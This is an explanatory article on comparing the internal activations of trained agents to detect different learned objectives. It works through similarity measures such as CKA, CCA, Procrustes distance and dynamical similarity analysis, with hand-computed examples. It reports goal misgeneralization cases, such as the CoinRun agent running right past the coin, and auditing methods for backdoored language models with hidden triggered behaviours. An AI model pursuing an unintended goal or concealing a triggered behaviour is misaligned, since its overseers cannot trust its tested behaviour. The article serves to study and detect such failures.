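# Comparing the internal representations of trained agents to detect different learned objectives

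## Why similar behaviour can hide different objectives

To compare the internal representations of two neural networks, a researcher gives both the same inputs, records the activity of their internal units and measures how closely the two records agree. Machine-learning researchers use such comparisons to study how networks change during training or as they get wider or deeper, and neuroscientists apply closely related methods to recordings from brains. AI safety researchers use them more narrowly, to look for differences in what systems have learned to pursue. Two trained systems can behave alike in every test so far and still have learned different objectives, and their internal activity might show the difference before their behaviour does.

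An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in modern systems a neural network computes that rule. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total. Training strengthens whatever computations happened to score well, but it does not copy the reward function into the network. Quite different computations can score equally well.

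A network computes in layers of units. For a given input, each unit outputs a number, and these numbers are the layer's activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) collects them in a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and calls this matrix the model's representation at that layer. A similarity measure is a formula that turns two such matrices, computed from the same inputs, into a single number. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It changes the weights and therefore the activations.

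### Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an agent trained to maximise a reward R collects little of it after some aspect of the environment changes, because the agent continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. This can happen even when the reward function is flawless. Goal misspecification is a separate fault, in which the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both.

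The word "capably" needs some pinning down, since an agent that walks into a wall also collects little reward. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path τ. One treats the path as the work of an agent with some goal, and averages over candidate rewards:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),$$

where η is the prior probability of each reward. The other treats it as the work of a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small gridworld the test worked: paths that headed competently for the goal's old position came out as an agent's with probability 0.9999, and paths from a policy that had merely lost its way with probability 0.0674. In larger environments the sums become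 intractable, so researchers usually guess at a plausible R′ and then look for behaviour that would refute the guess.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known case uses CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. An agent would therefore earn the same reward on all 100,000 training levels whether it was pursuing the coin or just going right. After 200 million time steps of training, they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles to reach the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin.

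In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It picked up the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a crude script that only moves right, sometimes jumping. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

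"Go right" describes only part of what the agent learned. The training algorithm produces two outputs, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value getting to the wall, and neither had learned the objective of getting the coin.

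Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more robust way to select levels. Both remedies depend on training levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, and a designer who has not foreseen that the agent could learn the wrong goal may not include any.

The problem also occurs outside games and reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to request from the user. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked for the value of 6. Under the paper's broader definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task but instead behaves consistently with some other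 task. This definition is convenient for classifying behaviour because it does not require an internal representation of a goal. However, it leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal, which a comparison of activations would need in order to detect different objectives.

### Training objective, learned objective and strategy

Studies in this area often use "objective" for several things at once. The training objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. The learned objective is the goal that best describes what the trained agent pursues, including in situations it was not trained on. The strategy is how the agent computes its actions. Two agents can differ in any one of these while the other two are the same or nearly the same.

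For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues define one reward that gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin and another that gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. The two rewards are identical on the training levels. If two agents start with the same weights and train on the same levels, one with each reward, every update will be identical. The two training objectives therefore produce the same agent, even though the designers had different intentions and wrote different code.

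*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example of a difference in learned objective. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its selection of mazes. They then gave every agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents still navigated the maze well (a trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, a random one 96), but many preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. The likely reason is that yellow on a screen consists of red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. This explanation fits imperfectly, because in a simpler version of the maze, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for only a little over half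 of the variation in its preference between a yellow gem and a red line.

The colour channels also show that the same difference between agents can be one of strategy in some mazes and one of goal in others. In the training mazes, using the red channel instead of the green one is a difference of strategy, since either way the agent goes to the yellow line. When a green line is added, it becomes a difference of goal.

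Some evidence supports calling such quirks "goals". In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents and let each choose between pairs of objects it had never met together. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. If the choices had been erratic, no ranking of the objects could have predicted them.

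Differences in strategy alone are easiest to find in arithmetic. Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face (8 + 6 = 2), can all give correct answers while using different methods. Some place the two numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that others average the two points on the circle and use the midpoint's position to find the answer. The method a network learns depends on details such as its width. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, despite their low-level differences, both kinds of network carry out the same abstract scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks share a strategy therefore depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, and anyone measuring their similarity has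 to choose that level, explicitly or implicitly.

### Three comparisons

Agents trained separately, such as two runs with different seeds or two companies' models, are awkward to compare because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other, and their layers may differ in width. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) nevertheless compared the language models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by learning a shared dictionary of features, with a small part reserved for features that only one model has. One of the Qwen-only features represented alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and turning it up or down changed how much the model censored its answers.

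A difference between two agents that behave similarly does not reveal which one has the unintended goal. Agreement can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents' failures were consistent across seeds, so a comparison of two CoinRun agents could correctly show that both had learned the same goal, even though that goal was unintended.

Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is easier, since the fine-tuned version starts from the original's weights and any change must come from the extra training. The comparison needs to show whether that training altered what the model pursues or only how it talks or what it knows. Here too, the fine-tuned model reflects its earlier training as well as the latest data. Brown and Young trained agents towards one object and then another, and found that values for the first object's features persisted after the second stage, even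 where the second goal did not include those features.

In the remaining case, an auditor checks a finished model against a trusted reference. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) assumes an authority that supplies the training data and knows the training recipe, so it can build a pool of reference models and measure how far the suspect model is from them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) requires less information. It takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the rare trigger of a hidden behaviour, so the reference learns to match the suspect except on that trigger, and large mismatches on new prompts point to where the auditor should look. Both methods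 count any difference from the reference against the suspect, so their conclusions depend on the reference being trustworthy.

### Why activations might help, and two errors

Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. An agent that pursues the coin has to work out where the coin is, while an agent that goes right does not, and this difference might show in their activations even on levels where both take the same path. There is some evidence that activations reflect goals in this way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies eleven channels, about halfway through a network trained to find cheese in mazes, whose activations track the cheese's location. Replacing those activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere shifted the network's behaviour towards that other location.

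*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for language models. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad data, either computer code or health advice. They monitored an internal feature that responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. With 5% bad data, the feature was already substantially more active, although the model still scored 0% on the test for harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. But the researchers knew which feature to monitor because they had already studied models that misbehaved openly. The 5% model was also not an early stage of the 75% one. The increased activity may reflect the bad examples in its training data, and does not establish that the model had begun to pursue a different objective.

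More generally, a comparison can raise a false alarm when agents pursue the same goal but have different activations. The two ways of adding on a clock face would cause this, and two seeds of the same training run might too. Klabunde and colleagues note that dissimilar representations can produce similar outputs. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence of different goals until we know how low the score falls for agents with the same goal.

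A similarity measure can also miss a difference, giving a high score to agents whose goals diverge. This may happen because the test inputs don't trigger the behaviour that differs. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested had a hidden behaviour of answering obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from Voldemort. Prompts that triggered it scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that merely came close scored 3.7, so an audit without any such fans would have had little evidence of the behaviour. The measure may also discard the aspect in which the agents differ, or the researcher may look at the wrong layer. In the CoinRun agent, for example, the actor and critic favour different proxies but share a convolutional network. Their representations in those shared layers are identical, so the difference between "move right" and "get to the wall"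 must arise in later layers.

Reducing missed differences tends to increase false positives, and vice versa. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Reserving part of the dictionary for such concepts recovered more of them than a standard dictionary did, but usually produced more false positives. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. The trade-off is worthwhile as long as someone has time to check the flags. But if the method flags any two agents trained from different random seeds, a flag gives no information about whether their goals differ.

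## How the similarity measures work

Two networks trained from different seeds have their units in different orders, so any measure that compares them must not depend on unit order. All the commonly used measures are also unaffected by some other changes to the representations, so they can't detect differences between agents that consist only of those changes. An invented pair of agents, small enough to work through by hand, illustrates this.

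### Two agents and eight states

Suppose a researcher shows two platform-game agents the same eight states. The states vary in three independent factors, which are coin position, wall position and scene layout. Each factor has the value +1 or −1, and every combination occurs once. Each agent has three units, one per factor, and a unit's activation is the factor's value multiplied by a strength. Agent A has strengths 3 for the coin, 1 for the wall and 5 for the layout. Agent B has strengths 1, 3 and 5. When all three factors are +1, A's activations are (3, 1, 5) and B's are (1, 3, 5). Moving the coin to its other position changes them to (−3, 1, 5) and (−1, 3, 5).

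The strengths describe how prominently the activations carry each factor. Later layers may or may not use that factor, so the strengths do not establish that A pursues the coin and B the wall. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for brains. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about it, but it is functional only if later processing uses that information. The measures below use only the activations.

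X is A's matrix and Y is B's. Each has eight rows (states) and three columns (units). Most of the measures first subtract each column's mean, which is already zero here because every factor is +1 in four states and −1 in the other four. The three factors are also uncorrelated, so we can treat them separately in the arithmetic below.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where the two systems may be a monkey's cortex and a computer model, and there is no sensible way to pair their units. RSA therefore compares relations between inputs. For each system, the researcher calculates the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, using a chosen distance measure. Lin and Kriegeskorte call the resulting table the representational dissimilarity matrix (*The topology and geometry of neural representations*, 2024).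 The researcher then correlates the entries of the two tables.

Eight states make 28 pairs. With squared Euclidean distance, each factor on which two states differ adds four times its squared strength. For agent A, a difference in the coin adds 36, one in the wall adds 4 and one in the layout adds 100. For agent B, these differences add 4, 36 and 100. Two states that differ only in the coin are nine times as far apart for A as for B. Yet the correlation between the two tables of distances is 0.88, or 0.93 using ranks instead of values. Most of this correlation comes from the layout, because both agents' representations separate the two layouts widely. For both agents, the 16 pairs that differ in layout are all at least 100 apart, while the other 12 are at most 40 apart.

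Rotating a representation, which means replacing its axes with new perpendicular ones, doesn't change the distances between inputs, so the RSA score stays the same. Renumbering the units is a special case of rotation. Multiplying all activations by the same constant also has no effect, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The rank version is also unaffected by any stretching of the distances that keeps their order. These properties allow comparisons between systems with different sizes and units of measurement, but changing the relative strengths of the factors does change the score, as in this case.

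### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) asks how well weighted sums of one network's units can match weighted sums of the other's. It finds the pair of sums with the highest correlation across the inputs, then the next pair, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\; w_Y^i}\ \operatorname{corr}\!\left(Xw_X^i,\; Yw_Y^i\right),$$

where each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network. To get a single score, researchers average the correlations ρ or their squares.

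In practice, a computer first replaces each matrix with an orthonormal basis for its columns, a set of perpendicular, unit-length directions that span the same space. This step divides out the strengths. Agent A's coin column is three times the coin factor and agent B's equals the coin factor, so after rescaling the two columns are the same. The same happens with the wall and the layout. All three correlations are exactly 1, so CCA treats the agents as identical.

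More generally, CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either representation, such as rotating it or stretching some directions and shrinking others. Agent B's matrix is such a transformation of agent A's, with the coin column divided by three and the wall column multiplied by three. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) set out the case for ignoring such changes in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a layer's activations X reach the next layer through weights W, replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the next layer's input unchanged. So agent B could behave just like agent A in every state, provided its next layer multiplied the coin signal by three and divided the wall signal by three. On this view, a measure that distinguishes A from B may be detecting a difference that has no effect on their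 behavior.

Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless argue against this degree of invariance because training is sensitive to the scale of directions in activation space. In linear models, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, which suggests that the amount of variation along a direction is informative. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to a pair of networks that agree only in their largest directions and a pair that agree only in their smallest.

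A measure with this invariance also fails when there are too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that it cannot distinguish one full-rank representation from another when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With eight states, the centred activations can span at most seven independent directions. Any two layers that span all seven will have perfect CCA correlations, even if one agent tracks the coin and the other tracks only noise. To compare layers of 768 units, the width used in the language model BERT base, a researcher needs well over 768 inputs for CCA to be informative.

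Two variants are meant to restore some sensitivity to strength. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest directions of variation, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, and then runs ordinary CCA on the rest. The wall accounts for only 1/35 of agent A's variance, and the coin for 1/35 of agent B's. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps all three factors and gives a mean correlation of 1. With a threshold of 95%, it drops the wall from A and the coin from B, and the score falls to 0.5 even though the agents are the same.

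Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\right|.$$

Here h_i is the i-th weighted sum of the first network's units and x_j is the activity of its j-th unit, so a direction counts for more if it accounts for more of that network's activity. If the first network is agent A and the directions are the three factors, the weights are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 5. But every correlation is 1, so their weighted average is also 1. PWCCA weights each match by its strength in the first network but doesn't compare the two agents' strengths.

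The weights also make PWCCA sensitive to rotation, because they add up absolute values unit by unit, and those sums change when the first network's axes rotate. PWCCA is not symmetric either, because only one of the two networks supplies the weights. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the terms in both the weights and the correlations gives the share of variance in one network that a linear regression on the other explains. This share does not depend on the axes, and for agents A and B it would also be 100%.

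### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closer in spirit to RSA. It begins with a table of similarities between inputs, usually the dot products of their activations, and measures how well the two networks' tables agree. For centred matrices, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

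where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula appears to compare units with units. However, the numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and these are the two tables of similarities between inputs. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the tables, if one reads each table as a long list of numbers. For representations like these it runs from 0 to 1.

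For agent A, the similarity of two states is ±9 for the coin, plus ±1 for the wall, plus ±25 for the layout, with a plus sign where the states agree. These are squared strengths. CKA then multiplies A's squared strengths by B's, giving 9 × 1 for the coin, 1 × 9 for the wall and 25 × 25 for the layout:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9+9+625}{81+1+625} = \frac{643}{707} \approx 0.91.$$

A factor that both agents encode with strength s contributes s⁴ to the numerator. The layout makes up 71% of each agent's variance but 97% of the numerator, so the score of 0.91 comes almost entirely from both agents representing the layout strongly.

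The same holds in real networks, where the directions are not tidy factors. Kornblith and colleagues write linear CKA in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a representation varies most. CKA compares every component of one network with every component of the other and weights each comparison by the product of the variances the two components explain. CCA makes the same comparisons but weights them equally.

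Rotating either representation or multiplying all its activations by a constant does not change CKA, but stretching individual directions does. The argument for choosing exactly these invariances is based on how networks train. If a network's initial weights have no preferred direction, training it on rotated activations produces the same distribution of outcomes as training it on the originals, whereas training it on arbitrarily linearly transformed activations would not. CKA also remains informative when there are more units than inputs, because rotations, unlike arbitrary linear transformations, preserve distances.

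Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function, called a kernel. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), originally a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. The researcher computes one table K of kernel values for the first network and another, L, for the second, and then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

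Here n is the number of inputs, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and multiplying by the matrix H subtracts the means of the rows and columns. HSIC grows with the scale of the activations. Kernel CKA removes that dependence by dividing the HSIC between the two networks by the geometric mean of each network's HSIC with itself. With a dot-product kernel, HSIC is about 840 between the two agents and about 923 between each agent and itself, so the ratio is again 0.91.

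The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. It falls towards zero as d grows, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly. Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which keeps the score independent of overall scale. For the invented agents A and B, the median distance is 10, and CKA is 0.89 when σ is 0.8 times the median, 0.72 at 0.4 times and 0.66 at 0.2 times. With a narrow kernel, states with different layouts all have a similarity close to zero, so the finer distinctions within a layout, where the agents disagree, count for more. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they used the linear one by default. But the choice can matter, as it does for A and B, when the difference of interest is small compared with something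 the agents share.

CKA became popular largely because of a sanity check in the same paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture from different seeds. They then counted how often the layer most similar to a given layer in one network was the layer in the same position in another. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and 11.1% with PWCCA. Simple averages of the CCA correlations did no better than PWCCA. The gap was far smaller for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where many of the corresponding layers could be found with every measure.

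That is good evidence that CKA can detect large-scale structure that networks share across seeds, but much weaker evidence about objectives. To find layer 5, a measure has to distinguish it from layers 4 and 6, and a measure dominated by each layer's largest directions can do this well. A difference in what two agents pursue may instead lie in a small direction, as it does here with the coin and the wall. Researchers have since proved more general weaknesses of CKA.

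### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes the most literal approach: rotate one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measure what is left. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, describe it as a classical measure that researchers often overlook. Following standard practice, they first centre each representation and divide it by its Frobenius norm, so that both have the same overall size. The squared distance is then

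$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{R^{\top}R = I}\lVert X - YR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*,$$

where the condition on R restricts it to rotations and reflections, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For normalised representations, the first two terms are 1 each and the squared distance lies between 0 and 2.

No rotation brings agents A and B closer, since each factor already lies on the same axis in both. Multiplying matching strengths gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 31, and the sum of squared strengths is 35 for each agent, so the squared distance is 2 − 2(31/35) = 0.23. A more direct way to get this number is to compare the agents' strengths, which differ by 2 for the coin, 2 for the wall and 0 for the layout. The squares of these differences add up to 8, and 8/35 is 0.23. All of the remaining distance therefore comes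 from the coin and the wall, and the layout affects it only by increasing the divisor.

Normalised Procrustes distance ignores rotation and overall scale, as linear CKA does, but it weights a shared factor of strength s by s² rather than s⁴. The layout therefore supplies 25 of the 31 units of agreement in the Procrustes calculation (81%), compared with 97% in CKA. Procrustes distance itself, the square root of the quantity above, also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. This is useful for clustering many agents by similarity.

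Scores of 0.91 and 0.23 are hard to compare because they are on different scales. To see which scores change with a larger difference between the agents, suppose agent A no longer represents the wall at all and agent B no longer represents the coin. The strengths become 3, 0, 5 for agent A and 0, 3, 5 for agent B.

| Measure | Original agents | A drops the wall, B drops the coin | Changes that leave the score alone |
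|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (correlated squared distances) | 0.88 | 0.85 | Rotation, overall scaling |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1 | 0.50 | Any invertible linear transformation |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.63 | Overall scaling |
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.89 | Rotation, overall scaling |
| Procrustes (squared distance, 0 = identical) | 0.23 | 0.53 | Rotation, overall scaling |

Linear CKA barely changes, although each agent has now lost all information about something the other still tracks. RSA with squared distances is hardly more sensitive, while the squared Procrustes distance more than doubles. CCA changes sharply, but only because the loss is total. If agent A kept the wall at a strength of 0.01, and agent B the coin, the mean correlation would return to 1. CCA depends on whether information is present, not on how prominent it is, so it suits someone who wants to know what later layers could use. CKA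 and Procrustes distance depend on prominence too. All of these numbers also depend on which eight states were chosen as inputs.

### Comparing dynamics in recurrent agents

Every measure so far ignores the order of the rows in the matrices. If the eight states were successive moments in a game, shuffling them the same way for both agents would not change any score. This matters for recurrent networks, which are common in agents that need memory. These networks feed their own activity back in as an input, so each state depends on earlier ones. Their computation consists partly of how activity changes over time, for example whether it settles at a fixed point, circles or drifts. A purely geometric measure may mistake two networks for different because their activity traces differently shaped paths under equivalent rules of motion, or miss a real difference because the paths are similar even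 though the rules differ.

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare the rules of motion. It begins by joining each recorded state to several earlier ones in a single longer list of numbers, called a delay embedding. It then reduces these lists to their main directions of variation and fits a matrix A that predicts each point from the one before it. A matrix can only describe linear motion, but Koopman operator theory shows that even a nonlinear system moves linearly if one describes it with enough functions of its state, and the delay embedding supplies an approximation to such a description. The last step compares the two fitted matrices:

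$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C^{\top}C = I}\ \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert_F .$$

This resembles Procrustes distance, except that the rotation C appears on both sides of A_y, because changing the axes changes the coordinates of both the system's current state and its next state.

Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes distance on 240 recurrent networks of various architectures, trained to remember the latest pulse (+1 or −1) on each of three channels. Earlier work had established that such networks all solve the task in the same way, with eight stable resting points arranged like the corners of a cube, so the measures should have found them similar. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture. DSA put nearly all of them at close to zero distance from one another, and a classifier using its distances could identify the architecture only slightly better than chance. DSA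 therefore avoided flagging networks as different when they shared a strategy and differed only in the shape of their activity.

A second test reversed the situation, using three kinds of network that made the same perceptual decision by different mechanisms. The researchers tuned the inputs so that the networks' average paths were indistinguishable. A classifier separated the three kinds almost perfectly from DSA distances and did much worse with Procrustes distances. The comparison somewhat favored DSA, which also used the noise in individual trials, while Procrustes distance was computed only from the matched averages. The third test is more convincing. When the researchers progressively deformed the ring on which a network's activity circulates, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they varied a related network from an open line to a closed ring, the DSA distance from the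 line stayed near zero until the ends were almost joined, and then jumped.

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) added CKA to the comparison. They first tested the measures on simulated chaotic systems with different amounts of added noise. Ideally, a score should not change as the noise shrinks, because the underlying system stays the same. DSA's score shifted by 0.017, Procrustes distance by 0.039 and CKA by 0.045. When they mixed in a second system and gradually faded it out, all three measures followed the change almost linearly. Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage here very slight, and DSA was also the furthest from zero when the underlying systems were the same.

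A harder test used networks that learned a task made up of simpler subtasks, such as remembering two signals through a delay and then choosing the weaker one. Some networks were pretrained on all the subtasks, some on only a few, and some on none. For some groups, the researchers then froze all weights except those on the inputs, so the networks had to reuse the internal dynamics they already had. Earlier research implied that the fully pretrained networks should be the most similar to networks trained directly on the full task, followed by the partly pretrained ones and then those with no pretraining. With 72 networks in each group, DSA recovered this order, while CKA and Procrustes distance did not meaningfully distinguish the groups.

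DSA was also the only one of the three measures for which, as expected, networks that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy. But the relationship was weak, with DSA distance explaining about 12% of the variation in accuracy differences across 3,456 comparisons. DSA also could not distinguish degrees of partial overlap in training. Moreover, the networks in this test differed in competence, whereas the agents that matter for goal misgeneralization are equally competent and differ in what they pursue. The results are a good reason to try DSA on recurrent agents, but they do not show that it can detect a difference in objectives.

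DSA can supplement a geometric measure but does not replace it. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* used both DSA and SVCCA on recurrent networks, and found that four factors that affected how much the networks' dynamics varied did not constrain their representations in the same way. DSA also requires more decisions from the researcher. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that the delay embedding must reach far enough into the past to capture the nonlinear motion, so the researcher must tune its length. The researcher must also choose how many directions to keep. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) automates this second choice with a rule that separates signal from noise by the size of the singular values. In a test on a three-dimensional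 chaotic system projected into 128 dimensions, the rule correctly found three dimensions even with moderate noise. DSA distances also have no natural threshold for "different", and *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* notes that researchers usually emphasise relative distances over absolute ones.

A more basic objection is that DSA does not reliably detect conjugacy, the property it is meant to test. Two systems are conjugate if the states of the first can be relabelled as states of the second so that both follow the same rule. DSA looks for the best rotation between two fitted matrices, but Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove in *Beyond DSA* that rotations and relabellings do not always correspond. The DSA distance can therefore be large between equivalent systems, when no rotation matches the relabelling, or small between systems that differ, when no relabelling matches the rotation.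 In one demonstration, they smoothly stretched the coordinates of a simple system that contracts towards a point, which leaves the dynamics equivalent. The DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8.

Ostrow and colleagues had already suggested allowing any invertible matrix in place of a rotation when the only question is whether two systems are conjugate. That would remove some false alarms but also allow more matches that correspond to no relabelling. Godara and colleagues instead search only among matrices that come from actual relabellings, and their score stayed below about 0.08 in the same demonstration. But they had given their method a family of relabellings that included the correct one, and nobody has such a family for two separately trained agents. In *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, Chen,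 Vedovati and colleagues (2025) try to learn the relabelling from the systems, as a nonlinear change of coordinates that matches their trajectories as nearly one-to-one as possible.

For agents there is one further complication. DSA assumes that a system runs on its own, but an agent receives new observations at every step, and its own actions help determine what they are. Two agents with the same internal dynamics can look different to DSA simply because they have wandered into different parts of a level. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, describe an extension that fits two matrices instead of one:

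$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t ,$$

where u is the input, A describes how the internal state evolves by itself and B describes how inputs push it. The method looks for the rotation that best aligns the effects of an input over successive steps (B, AB, A²B and so on), and then reports separate distances for the internal dynamics and for the response to inputs. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to recurrent networks in three reinforcement learning environments, and takes the input to be the current observation together with the previous action and reward.

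Huang and Rajan used the method on simulated flies trained with reinforcement learning to track an odour to its source. The five most successful agents responded to inputs differently from five failed ones, but the two groups' internal dynamics did not differ significantly. Plain DSA has no separate term for the response to inputs. An agent that pursues a coin and one that only moves right would plausibly differ in how they respond to the sight of a coin.

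## Choosing the inputs and layers to compare

A similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the agents. Agent A represents the coin, wall and layout with strengths of 3, 1 and 5, and agent B represents them with strengths of 1, 3 and 5. Without any change to either agent's weights, their CKA can be anywhere from 0.22 to 1, depending on which states a researcher shows them.

### Inputs that separate the goals

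Suppose the researcher keeps only the four states that share one layout. The layout column is now constant, so subtracting its mean turns it into zeros, and the large component on which the agents agreed disappears from both similarity tables. Only the coin and the wall remain:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9+9}{81+1} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22.$$

Now suppose the layout varies but the coin and the wall always coincide, as they did on the CoinRun training levels. If c is their shared position and l the layout, A's activations are (3c, c, 5l) and B's are (c, 3c, 5l). The two position units together contribute the same amount, either 10 or −10, to each entry of A's similarity table and the matching entry of B's. The tables are therefore identical, and CKA is exactly 1. Adding more training levels or switching to another measure would not help, because swapping B's first two units turns its matrix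 into A's for any number of these levels, and all the usual measures ignore the order of the units.

The cases in between follow a simple formula. Let r be the correlation between coin position and wall position across the states. With the layout fixed,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{18 + 82r^2}{82 + 18r^2}.$$

The positions of the coin and the wall have to vary independently, because CKA is 1 whether their correlation r is 1 or −1. Levels where the coin is always at the opposite end from the wall are therefore as useless as levels where the coin is always beside the wall. Adding a few separating states to a large ordinary sample also helps little. CKA is still 0.97 when the coin and wall coincide in 99% of states, compared with 0.45 when they coincide in 75% (r = 0.5). It is better to compute CKA only on a balanced set of separating states.

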